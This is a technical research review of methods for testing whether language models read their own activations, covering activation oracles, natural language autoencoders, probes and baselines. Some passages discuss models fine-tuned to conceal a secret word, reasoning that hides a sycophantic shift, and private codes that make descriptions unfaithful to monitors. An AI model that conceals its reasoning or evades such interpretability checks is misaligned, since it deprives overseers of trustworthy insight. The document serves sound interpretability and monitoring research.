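A language model that reads activations may be able to reconstruct the text behind them, and that text may be enough to answer the question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that Llama did equally well on six kinds of factual question with the text as with its own activations. Ministral-8B did better with the text alone, averaging 0.68, compared with 0.61 for a copy trained to read Ministral's activations.

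The untrained Patchscopes method did much worse, scoring 0.38 for Llama and 0.27 for Ministral, even though it produced one output for each layer where the vector was inserted and got credit if any of them contained the answer. Its scores were also unstable. When the team reran the Llama evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, a bigger change than many reported self-advantages.

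These scores show that a reader can do well on this benchmark from the text alone. To test whether the activations contain enough of the text, the team trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct passages from their layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset. Given the activations at every token, it reproduced the benchmark's prompts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text and the question again averaged 0.64.

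Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher, with BLEU scores of 13 for T5, an older model also tested as a reconstructor, and 6 for Llama. Answers based on these reconstructions still matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. These results don't prove that trained readers work by recovering the text, but a high score on such questions can't rule it out.

### Answering from the reader's own knowledge

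A better test uses facts that only the source has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented a set of people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned the source on biographies and interviews about them. They made three versions of this dataset, which is called PersonaQA. In the original version, a person's attributes match what the name suggests. The second version shuffles the attributes among the people. In the third, called Fantasy, the attributes are also made up. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with Llama as both source and reader.

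| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On countries, the trained reader's score falls from 0.72 to 0.03 when the attributes are shuffled. The team checked that the source had learned the Fantasy facts, but neither method recovered any of them. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled version, mainly for sports and board games. The team attributes this to chance, because these categories have few possible answers and Patchscopes produces many outputs.

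A reader that draws on its own knowledge would behave this way, but the facts may also have been hard to extract from the source's activations. A follow-up experiment with 200 invented people and at most ten values per attribute suggests they were hard to extract. The team fitted a logistic probe to activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy averaged 0.25, compared with 0.10 for guessing among ten equally common values. So a reader could have missed most of these facts even if it relied entirely on the activations.

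The same follow-up also gives stronger evidence that the reader draws on its own knowledge. The team taught the Fantasy facts to both the reader and the source, and the reader averaged 0.24. When the same trained reader read an ordinary Llama that had never learned those facts, it averaged 0.27, so its accuracy hardly depended on whether the source knew the answers.

A reader that ignores the activations it is given can still show a large self-advantage when siblings hold different beliefs. If A and B give different answers to 20% of questions, a copy of A that always reports its own beliefs will be right about A's beliefs on 100% of questions and about B's on 80%. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose collecting inputs on which the reader and source give different answers, then checking whether the source's activations change the reader's answers. A reader that ignored the activations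 would keep giving its own answers.

### Text inversion in Activation Oracles

Activation Oracles are especially likely to recover text, since their training rewards it. In *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), some 600,000 of about a million training examples required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations it received. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, use "text inversion" to mean answering by reconstructing nearby text. They tested the published oracle for Qwen3-32B on three tasks in which nearby text doesn't give away the answer.

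In the first, Qwen received an arithmetic problem, and the oracle predicted the result from Qwen's activations before Qwen wrote anything. The oracle kept predicting the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true result was 138 or −8369.

The second task was to detect sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues chose moral dilemmas on which Qwen changed its verdict when told the user's preference, although its written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning Qwen wrote without being told the preference. The oracle's AUC was 0.60 when it received the whole response, and a probe fitted to the same activations reached 0.77. But they scored the probe on its own training data, and the test had only ten prompts of each kind. With one response per prompt, guessing would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

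The third task used logic puzzles with and without a crucial piece of information. Jakkli and colleagues inserted identical neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", into Qwen's reasoning about both versions. They then gave the oracle the activations at those phrases and asked whether anything was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

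Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think these results make oracles look worse than they are. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activations contain. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83 when Bauer and colleagues ranked responses by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". This bias can explain the weak sycophancy result only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUC from the oracle's final answers. It might also hide small differences in the puzzle task, but it doesn't explain the failure to name what was missing. An AUC of 0.83 also doesn't show where the signal came from, because sycophantic reasoning may be recognisable from its wording.

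The number of activations also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning and graded the explanations out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher.

The oracle still has an advantage over that baseline because it was trained on this kind of question and the ordinary Qwen was not. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model the same way but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider this early run strong evidence.

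Text inversion can't explain everything that readers recover. Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle trained on unmodified Gemma-2-9B to versions of that model fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompts, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner version of this test with siblings. Its readers had learned to describe activations well enough for a second model to reconstruct them from the descriptions. The team fine-tuned three siblings from each of four base models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The base model's reader then described the activations of all three siblings on the same prompts. At positions where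 the text was identical, the descriptions contained the sibling's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another sibling's word at most 2.8% of the time. Because the reader and text were the same, only the activations can account for the difference. The experiment doesn't measure a self-advantage, because no sibling reads its own activations.

### Baselines for both models

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations. A comparison between siblings needs two baselines for each pairing of reader and source. In the no-activation baseline, the reader gets the question without an informative activation, and in the input-only baseline, it also gets the text the source processed.

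Both baselines can differ between pairings when the right answer depends on the source. In this invented example, reader A predicts which answer each of two siblings will choose:

| What reader A receives | Correct about A | Correct about B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without an informative activation | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Question and text | 80% | 69% | 11 |
| Question and activations | 84% | 72% | 12 |

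With activations, A predicts itself with 84% accuracy and B with 72%, a self-advantage of 12 points. Without activations, the accuracies are 80% and 69%, a self-advantage of 11 points. A researcher who measured the input-only baseline for A alone would see that activations add 4 points and might conclude that A reads something in itself that the text doesn't reveal. B's activations add almost as much, 3 points, so an estimate that subtracts baselines needs one for each source.

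If the right answers are the same for both sources, reader A receives the same question and text for both, so each baseline needs only one measurement. The baselines are still useful, because if a reader scores 95% from the text alone, activations can add little. When the source is fixed and the readers vary, each reader needs its own baselines.

The no-activation baseline should use the trained reader, because training can change what a model is willing to say. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about Qwen's responses on three topics censored in China. The oracle recognised the censorship in five of nine trials with Qwen's activations and in seven of nine without them. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training had made the oracle itself less censored. Nine trials are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but the results give no sign that it needed them.

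The baseline also depends on how the researcher removes the activations. Leaving the vectors out gives the reader a kind of prompt that wasn't in its training data, which may hurt its performance. Substituting activations from an unrelated text keeps the format familiar but can suggest a wrong answer. Running both versions would show how much the choice affects the baseline.

The input-only baseline is harder to interpret when the reader is also the source. Model A recomputes its own activations as it reads the text, so any special access it has to them could also raise its baseline score. A may therefore have special access even if it does equally well with the text and with the stored activations. Giving the same text to sibling B and to an unrelated model would show how much of A's score each can match.

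## Can reconstruction fidelity be matched between two models?

Each new question needs its own probe, but reconstruction gives a single number that doesn't depend on the question. One model describes an activation in words, another turns the words back into a vector, and the distance between this vector and the original measures how much the description left out. A researcher can match this number between model A and its sibling B, but the two arms of a self-reading experiment may still carry different information. The answer to a particular question may be recoverable from one model's reconstructions but not from the other's.

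### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the method. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both initialized from the source model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, which has only the source's layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the description. A learned affine map then turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

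Unmodified copies of the source model produce nonsense when given an activation in this way, so the team first fine-tunes both models on summaries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. The two models then train together on new activations, without summaries. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards closer reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the team relies on the initial fine-tuning and a penalty on large changes in wording to keep it in ordinary English.

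The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial fine-tuning and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

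FVE is hard to compare between models because its denominator, the variance of the activations, can differ between them. The team rescales every activation to length 1, which makes the variance 1 − ‖*h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the mean activation. The variance is therefore small for a model whose activations are similar to one another. If the reconstruction also has length 1, its squared error is 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. As an invented example, suppose the average cosine is 0.9 for both A and B, so the error is 0.2 for each. If the variance is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the FVE is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. B would need an average cosine of 0.95 to reach 0.75.

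FVE also depends on how much training the autoencoder had. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports an FVE of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 20,000 documents. Anthropic reached 0.75 with 100,000. If A and B each have their own autoencoder, a researcher could equalise the two FVEs just by training one autoencoder for longer, without learning anything about the models' activations.

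### One autoencoder applied to fine-tuned siblings

Applying a single autoencoder to both models avoids this problem. The closest published case is *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which took the public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and applied each to 20 siblings of its original model, all fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. In this report's terms, this is a reader-fixed design, except that FVE scores the verbalizer and the reconstructor together.

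The activations came from four positions in each of ten neutral sentences and ten prompts that try to extract the secret word. The team computed the variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and used it for all the siblings. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation:

activation shift = (squared distance between the sibling's activation and the original's) / variance

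Both activations come from the same position in the same prompt. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations typically lie from their average. For each kind of prompt, the table gives the siblings' median shift, then their mean change in FVE. A positive change in FVE means the original model's autoencoder reconstructed the siblings' activations better than the original model's.

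| Original model | Secret-word prompts: shift / change in FVE | Neutral prompts: shift / change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 / +0.101 | 0.088 / +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 / −0.019 | 0.097 / +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 / −0.045 | 0.101 / +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 / −0.309 | 0.177 / −0.075 |

Only the Llama autoencoder showed a clear self-advantage. The Qwen autoencoder did better on all 20 siblings than on Qwen itself, and both Gemma autoencoders did better on the siblings when the prompts were neutral. On secret-word prompts, the small Gemma losses were not significant for any sibling. The Llama siblings lost 0.24 to 0.39 in FVE on those prompts, but still scored about as high as the original Qwen because the larger models started higher.

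The shared variance may explain some of the gains. It puts all the models on one scale, but a sibling's FVE is then no longer the share of its own variance that the reconstruction explains. In an invented example, the original model has a variance of 0.8 and a reconstruction error of 0.24, so its FVE is 0.70. Fine-tuning makes the sibling's activations more alike, which lowers the variance to 0.6 and the error to 0.18. The sibling's FVE is still 0.70 measured against its own variance, but 0.775 against the original's. Pulling every activation 13% of the way towards the average would lower the variance by about a quarter, with an activation shift of only about 0.02. Reporting FVE with both denominators would show whether the Qwen siblings are really easier to describe.

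The strength of fine-tuning affects FVE, but the size of the effect varies between models. Three Qwen siblings trained on harmful advice and one trained for a more human conversational tone, all with LoRA, showed no significant change in FVE. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had gone through further pre-training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, was so different that the autoencoder became unusable. Gemma-3-27B lost only 0.045 FVE at a median shift of 0.516, whereas Llama lost 0.309 at 0.720. Across individual activations, FVE fell by 0.28 per unit of shift for Llama and by 0.10 or less for the other three.

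If an autoencoder kept returning its reconstruction of the original model's activation, FVE should fall by nearly one unit per unit of shift, provided the shift is unrelated to the autoencoder's existing errors. The measured drops in FVE were all much smaller, so even Llama's reconstructions must have captured more than half of the shift. The descriptions therefore probably conveyed much of what was new in the siblings. This fits Torrielli and colleagues' finding that their readers could name each sibling's own secret word.

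FVE is a poor guide to whether a verbalization contains the secret word. In another experiment, the team verbalized the difference between each sibling's activations and the original's. Gemma-3-12B, whose FVE had barely changed, was the worst of the four at naming the secret word. Llama, whose FVE had fallen most, did considerably better.

### Mapping a sibling's activations

The failure on Qwen2.5-Coder doesn't mean that its activations hold less information. They may hold it in coordinates that the autoencoder can't interpret, and an alignment map can test this. The procedure is as follows:

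1. Run A and B on the same texts and store both activations at each chosen token.
2. Fit a matrix *W* and an offset *b* that minimise the average of ‖*h*_A − (*W h*_B + *b*)‖².
3. On new texts, calculate the FVE of the mapped activations, with A's activations as the target.
4. Apply a probe trained on A's activations to the mapped ones, and compare its accuracy with that of a new probe fitted to B's original activations.

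Only the probes in the last step require labels; fitting the map does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new probe is right 84% of the time on B's activations, A's probe is right 78% of the time after mapping, and chance is 50%. The map has then retained 28/34, or 82%, of the above-chance accuracy. FVE and retained accuracy can give different results, so a researcher should report both.

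An affine map has an advantage over a more powerful adapter because it can't make a property more decodable for linear probes, apart from effects of limited data or regularisation. Applying a linear probe after the map is the same as applying some other linear probe to the original activations. Unlike the linear projection of Li, Guo and colleagues, a nonlinear adapter such as the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* can compute part of the answer itself.

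*Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows that an affine map can restore probe accuracy in very small models, which had eight layers and 256-dimensional activations and were trained on made-up stories. The accuracy of probes fitted to one of these models fell almost to chance after the model trained for another 1,500 steps. Probes were also at chance on models trained from a different random start, in all six pairs tested. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the original accuracy in all nine cases. The paper cites concurrent work that found the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

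A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required a change that also stretched or mixed 16 to 64 directions. So siblings can differ by more than the rotation described at the start and still hold the same linearly decodable content.

In the same paper, when the researcher trained a model to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions, even newly fitted probes could no longer decode some of the story details. If a new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the coordinates have changed. If both fail, that class of probe can no longer decode the property, and mapping the activations into another model's space won't restore it.

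### Degrading a model's own activations to match

Mapping fixes one asymmetry but introduces another, because A receives its own activations intact and B's through an imperfect map. If the map's FVE is 0.80, A may read its own activations better than B's simply because its own contain no reconstruction error.

One proposed control would remove this difference by sending A's own activations on an equally lossy round trip. The researcher would fit a map from B to A and another from A to B, then send A's activations into B's space and back.

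The round trip alone isn't lossy enough. If each model's activations predict 80% of the variance of the other's along one direction, mapping B's activations to A gives an FVE of 0.80. The round trip shrinks A's own activations to 0.8 of their size, so the error is only 0.2², or 4% of the variance, and the FVE is 0.96. A probe could undo even that loss by multiplying the result by 1.25. The researcher therefore has to add noise, in this example with 16% of the original variance, to bring the FVE down to 0.80.

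Reader A then answers the same questions from three kinds of vector. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| What reader A receives | FVE | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A's own activations | 1.00 | 84% |
| A's own activations after the lossy round trip | 0.80 | 78% |
| B's activations, mapped to A | 0.80 | 75% |

The original self-advantage is 9 points. Six of them disappear when A's activations carry as much error as B's, which leaves 3 points that the amount of error doesn't explain. If the reader is trained, its training data should include all three kinds of vector. Otherwise it might do badly on the noisy ones just because they are unfamiliar.

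The kind of noise matters too. Spreading it evenly over all directions is simple, but the map from B may lose far more in some directions than in others. The researcher could instead take the errors that the map from A to B makes on other texts and add them to A's activations while they are in B's space. For least-squares maps, this gives both arms the same expected error in every direction. But it also degrades any information in A's activations that B's can't predict, and a real self-advantage might depend on that information. It would be sensible to run both versions and see whether the result changes.

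The sibling's error also has two possible sources. The map may have lost part of B's activation, or B may have computed something different from A, in which case the mapped vector can be faithful to B and still be far from A's. To tell these apart, the researcher can map B's activations to A and back. If they return almost unchanged, the map has lost little, and most of the 20% error reflects a difference between the models.

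### Why equal FVE is not equal information

FVE weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the direction matters for the question. Suppose a yes/no property is encoded along a single direction that has 1% of the variance. A reconstruction that omits only this direction has an FVE of 0.99, but a probe for the property does no better than guessing. A reconstruction that preserves this direction but loses a fifth of the remaining variance has an FVE of only 0.80, but the probe works as well as it does on the original activations.

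Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that when an autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a written description, this shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation. A description can contain that information even if it is false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure, except that for one of them Claude was told to make every statement in the initial descriptions false. After the initial fine-tuning, the autoencoder given false descriptions had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the standard one. After reinforcement learning, the values were 0.68 and 0.70. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and compared them with the texts. It rated 0.7% of the claims from the autoencoder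 given false descriptions as plausible, compared with 7.6% from the standard one. The standard autoencoder's rate had fallen from 21% before reinforcement learning, even though its FVE had risen.

The experimenters suggest that a few correct details account for most of the reconstruction fidelity. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. They trained another autoencoder only on the last paragraph of each description, which is about the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also note that the false claims may relate to the text in a systematic way that the reconstructor can learn. If the final token matters this much, two siblings could have similar FVE simply because they were given the same text and their activations come from the same final token.

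*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests single claims in descriptions from the public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model changes one specific claim and leaves the rest of the description alone. The claim counts as grounded if the reconstruction gets noticeably worse. Of 1,517 claims, between 1.6% and 4.2% were grounded, depending on how large a drop the test required, and the paper uses 2% as its main figure. The reconstruction score was 0.84. This score is a cosine rather than an FVE, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to mismatched activations and 1 to a perfect match.

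The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A related test detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. There may also have been little for the verbalizer to report. Probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, and the general subject with about 18%. Replacing the content words in a description with neutral filler lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.04, whereas paraphrasing left it at 0.75, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist. Two siblings that represent the gist equally well could therefore get the same score even if only one encodes the detail a question is about.

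*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to decide which of several descriptions fitted an activation. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the right description by a single false claim, it chose correctly 60.2% of the time. With only 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 points, so its accuracy here may be no better than the 50% expected by chance.

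More reconstruction training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained twelve autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them at intervals. Scores on all their evaluations improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind the answer to a mathematics problem. On other tests, such as naming a secret word, the descriptions kept improving for most of the training. Qwen3-8B was the source throughout, so higher FVE can accompany more or less accessible information, depending on the question.

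### Private codes and unreported content

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together can also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows this with the made-up stories, whose correct descriptions are known exactly. In one, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another object made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the false word.

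Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction.

The public autoencoders show little sign of private codes. The paraphrase result above counts against them, and Denamganaï found that having another model rewrite a description reduced fidelity by only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of a different activation. But codes could easily mislead a comparison of siblings. An autoencoder trained on A might use a code that fits A's activations better than B's, which would give A the higher FVE even if a human reader learned as much from B's descriptions as from A's. Scoring both sets of descriptions with a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer would reveal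 most of this difference.

A verbalizer can also leave out content that the activation contains. In a second set of made-up stories, about customers in a marketplace, probes identified some details 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. The paper also found a gap in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where the verbalizer was less precise than a probe at reporting which words had occurred in the text. After a redesign, the researcher could decode those words from the verbalizer's internal state with a precision of about 0.80, but the words it wrote still had a precision of only 0.56 to 0.63. Some of the information had reached the verbalizer and was lost when it wrote the description.

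For a comparison of siblings, FVE therefore needs a second measurement, made with the same probe before and after reconstruction. Here is an invented case in which FVE is equal and the loss isn't:

| Source | FVE | Probe accuracy on original activations | Probe accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 88% | 85% |
| B | 0.75 | 88% | 69% |

The two models have equal FVE, and their original activations are equally decodable, but a reader given the reconstructions is much more likely to succeed with A's. Researchers who use reconstruction therefore still have to measure properties one by one.

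### Training content to be decodable

Researchers who control the training of both models have another option. They could make the relevant content easy to decode from the start. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* adds small linear predictors, called auxiliary heads, to a model while it trains. Each head reads the activation at a chosen layer and tries to predict something known about the text, such as whether a particular word occurred in it. The training loss becomes

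loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × loss of the heads

so the model itself learns to keep this content in a form that a linear predictor can use. The weight *w* sets how much this counts relative to predicting the next token.

In the small story models, newly fitted probes then recovered the chosen details perfectly, while language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats. New verbalizers produced the correct details almost every time, and private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, the researcher chose 64 words. New probes detected them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. Loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Verbalizers improved less than the probes. About 44% of the words in their output had occurred in the text, compared with 6% for the model without heads.

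Siblings trained with the same heads should expose the chosen content about equally well, and new probes could confirm this. Checking the heads' own training loss isn't enough. With 512 words, one version of the heads reached a low loss by almost always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes found nothing. The heads also had no effect on words the researcher hadn't chosen.

This approach can't equate two existing models without changing them, and later fine-tuning can undo it. When the researcher continued training Pythia-160M without the heads, the AUC for the more frequent of the chosen words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000, close to the level of a model that never had heads. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. A sibling created by ordinary fine-tuning, without the heads, would probably lose the content while its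 parent kept it.

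## How is a comparison with equated information carried out?

No published study appears to have combined probes, baselines, equated sources and a crossed design in one test of self-reading. The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately. It compares two siblings, A and B, and each serves as both source and reader.

1. Before running any reader, fix the questions, token positions, layers, classes of probe and main score, and decide how large a difference between the sources will still count as equal.
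2. Divide the texts into separate sets for fitting probes, equating the sources, checking the result, training the readers and testing them.
3. Fit the probes to each source under the fairness rules for control tasks, and record usable information, accuracy and control accuracy on held-out texts.
4. Measure the no-activation and input-only baselines for every pairing of reader and source.
5. Equate the sources, then use new probes and new texts to check that they really are equal.
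6. Train both readers equally on both sources, in several independent runs.
7. Test all four pairings on the same texts, with the original activations and again with the equated ones.
8. Report how much of each gap comes from the source and how much from the pairing, with intervals that cover both the choice of texts and the training runs.

The choices in step 1 can decide the result. Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on questions where two models disagreed. On the Mintaka dataset, Gemma's lead was 0.023 averaged over layers, which was not significant, and 0.056 at the best layer, which was significant. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B's lead was a significant 0.022 on average but a non-significant 0.012 at the best layer. A researcher who picks the layer after seeing such numbers can therefore get either a significant or a non-significant result.

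### Separating the source from the pairing

Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, so that chance is 50%. All figures in this example are invented.

| | A's activations | B's activations | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 90% | 75% | – |
| Reader A | 80% | 65% | +15 |
| Reader B | 74% | 68% | −6 |

Reader A seems to have a self-advantage of 15 points, and reader B a disadvantage of 6. Both figures mix the source effect *S*, which is how much easier A's activations are for either reader, with the match effect *M*, which is how much a reader gains when the activations are its own. A third quantity, *R*, is how much better A is than B as a reader in general. If the three simply add to an average score *m*, then

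*a*(A, A) = *m* + ½*R* + ½*S* + ½*M*

*a*(A, B) = *m* + ½*R* − ½*S* − ½*M*

*a*(B, A) = *m* − ½*R* + ½*S* − ½*M*

*a*(B, B) = *m* − ½*R* − ½*S* + ½*M*

where *a*(A, B) is again reader A's accuracy on B's activations. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves reader A's gap, and subtracting the third from the fourth leaves reader B's:

*S* + *M* = 15

−*S* + *M* = −6

Adding these gives *M* = 4.5, and subtracting them gives *S* = 10.5. So 10.5 of reader A's 15 points come from the source and 4.5 from the match. Reader B gains the same 4.5 points from reading its own activations but loses 10.5 because they are harder to read. *M* is the average self-advantage calculated earlier for Li and colleagues' experiments, and *R* is 1.5 here.

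The paper's activation-patching results show that the split depends on the score. One score measures whether a reader predicted that the source's answer would change, and the other measures whether it predicted the right answer. The effects below are calculated from the paper's figures. A positive source effect means that Qwen3-8B was easier to predict than Llama-3.1-8B.

| Score | Source effect | Match effect |
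|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer changes (F1) | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| What the answer is | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| Both right | 13.9 | 8.4 |

The two sources were about equally predictable when the task was to predict whether the answer would change, but Qwen was much easier to predict when the reader had to name the answer. Equating the sources on the first task would therefore have left a large difference on the second.

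### When the effects don't add

We can't tell from four scores whether the effects add, since four equations with four unknowns fit any four numbers. Additivity is an assumption, and it often looks doubtful because a weak reader probably gains less from an informative source than a strong reader does.

Suppose instead that each reader turns a fixed share of the available information into correct answers, whoever the source is. Let *d*_A and *d*_B be the probe's accuracy above chance on each source, and *f*_A and *f*_B the shares that the readers convert. Reader A then scores 50 + *f*_A*d*_A on its own activations, and so on. Neither reader does better for being matched with its source, but the formula for the match effect gives

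*M* = ½(*f*_A − *f*_B)(*d*_A − *d*_B)

With *f*_A = 0.8, *f*_B = 0.6, *d*_A = 40 and *d*_B = 25, reader A scores 82 on A's activations and 70 on B's, while reader B scores 74 on A's and 65 on B's, so *M* is 1.5 points. The false match effect is positive when the better reader is also the more decodable source, as might happen if A is the larger sibling, and negative when the better reader is the less decodable source.

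This can't account for much of the 4.5 points in the main example, since the two readers there are almost equally good. There is also a simple check that doesn't require additivity. Reader A beats reader B on A's activations (80 to 74), and reader B beats reader A on B's (68 to 65). Any rescaling that keeps the order of scores within each source preserves both leads, so *M* stays positive. The patching results also show this pattern when both answers are scored together. But if one model reads both sources better, the sign of *M* can depend on the scale.

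A researcher needs more than four numbers to test additivity. One option is to repeat the experiment on properties with different gaps in decodability. If *M* grows with the gap, each reader probably converts a share of the available information.

### Scores as a share of the probe's

Dividing by the probe's accuracy above chance puts the two sources on a common scale:

share = (reader's accuracy − chance) / (probe's accuracy − chance)

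The formula is exact for the kind of reader in the first section's example, which gives the probe's answer but sometimes flips it at random. If the probe's accuracy on a yes/no question is *p* and the reader flips the answer with probability *e*, the reader's accuracy is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = ½ + (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

so the share is 1 − 2*e*, whatever the value of *p*. A difference in shares then means that the reader made more mistakes of its own on one source. In the main example, the shares are:

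| | A's activations | B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Reader B | 0.60 | 0.72 |

For instance, reader B gets 18 of the 25 points available from its own activations, a share of 0.72. This is 0.12 higher than its share on its sibling's activations, although its raw score is 6 points lower on its own. Splitting the shares the same way gives a source effect of 0.015 and a match effect of 0.135. Normalising has removed nearly all of the source effect without changing any activations.

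However, a language model can find information that a linear probe misses, so the probe's score is not a strict ceiling and the model's share can exceed 1. If the model finds such information in only one source, the shares will favour that source. Repeating the calculation with more powerful probes would expose some of these cases.

Shares are also noisy when the probe is close to chance. With 1,000 independent test texts, the standard error of reader A's 65% on B is about 1.5 points. Dividing by B's 25 points gives a standard error of 0.06 for the share. The share for reader A's 80% on A has a standard error of about 0.03. The probe's accuracy is also an estimate, and its error affects every share calculated from it.

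Finally, the readers have to be able to do the task. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. Their reports were at chance, but linear probes fitted to the activations of two of the models detected the change 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. The share would be about zero for both models despite this large difference in decodability, but that would not show that they read themselves equally well. Ferrara also tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes, and it made almost no errors on new ones. Including a reader known to succeed would similarly show whether a comparison of siblings could have detected an advantage.

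### Matching items, layers or properties

Matching selects material with equal information in both sources, so the scores don't need to be normalised. A researcher might measure many properties in both sources and keep those for which usable information, accuracy and control accuracy are equal in both. Matching on accuracy alone isn't enough, as Hewitt and Liang's two ELMo layers showed. The researcher could also match single texts, or keep the questions and choose a more informative layer of B.

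The main statistical danger is regression to the mean. Suppose A leads B by 15 points on the average property, and the researcher keeps properties where the measured lead is zero. Some of these really are equal, but others look equal because measurement error happened to favour B. If 80% of the variance in the measured leads is real and the rest is error, the expected true lead at a measured lead of *x* is

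15 + 0.8(*x* − 15)

assuming that the relationship is linear. At *x* = 0 this gives 3 points, so the supposedly matched properties still favour A. A reader that converts 70% of the available accuracy would show a gap of about 2 points for that reason alone. The problem is worse for single texts, where one probe's success or failure says little. If only 30% of the variance were real, 10.5 of the original 15 points would remain.

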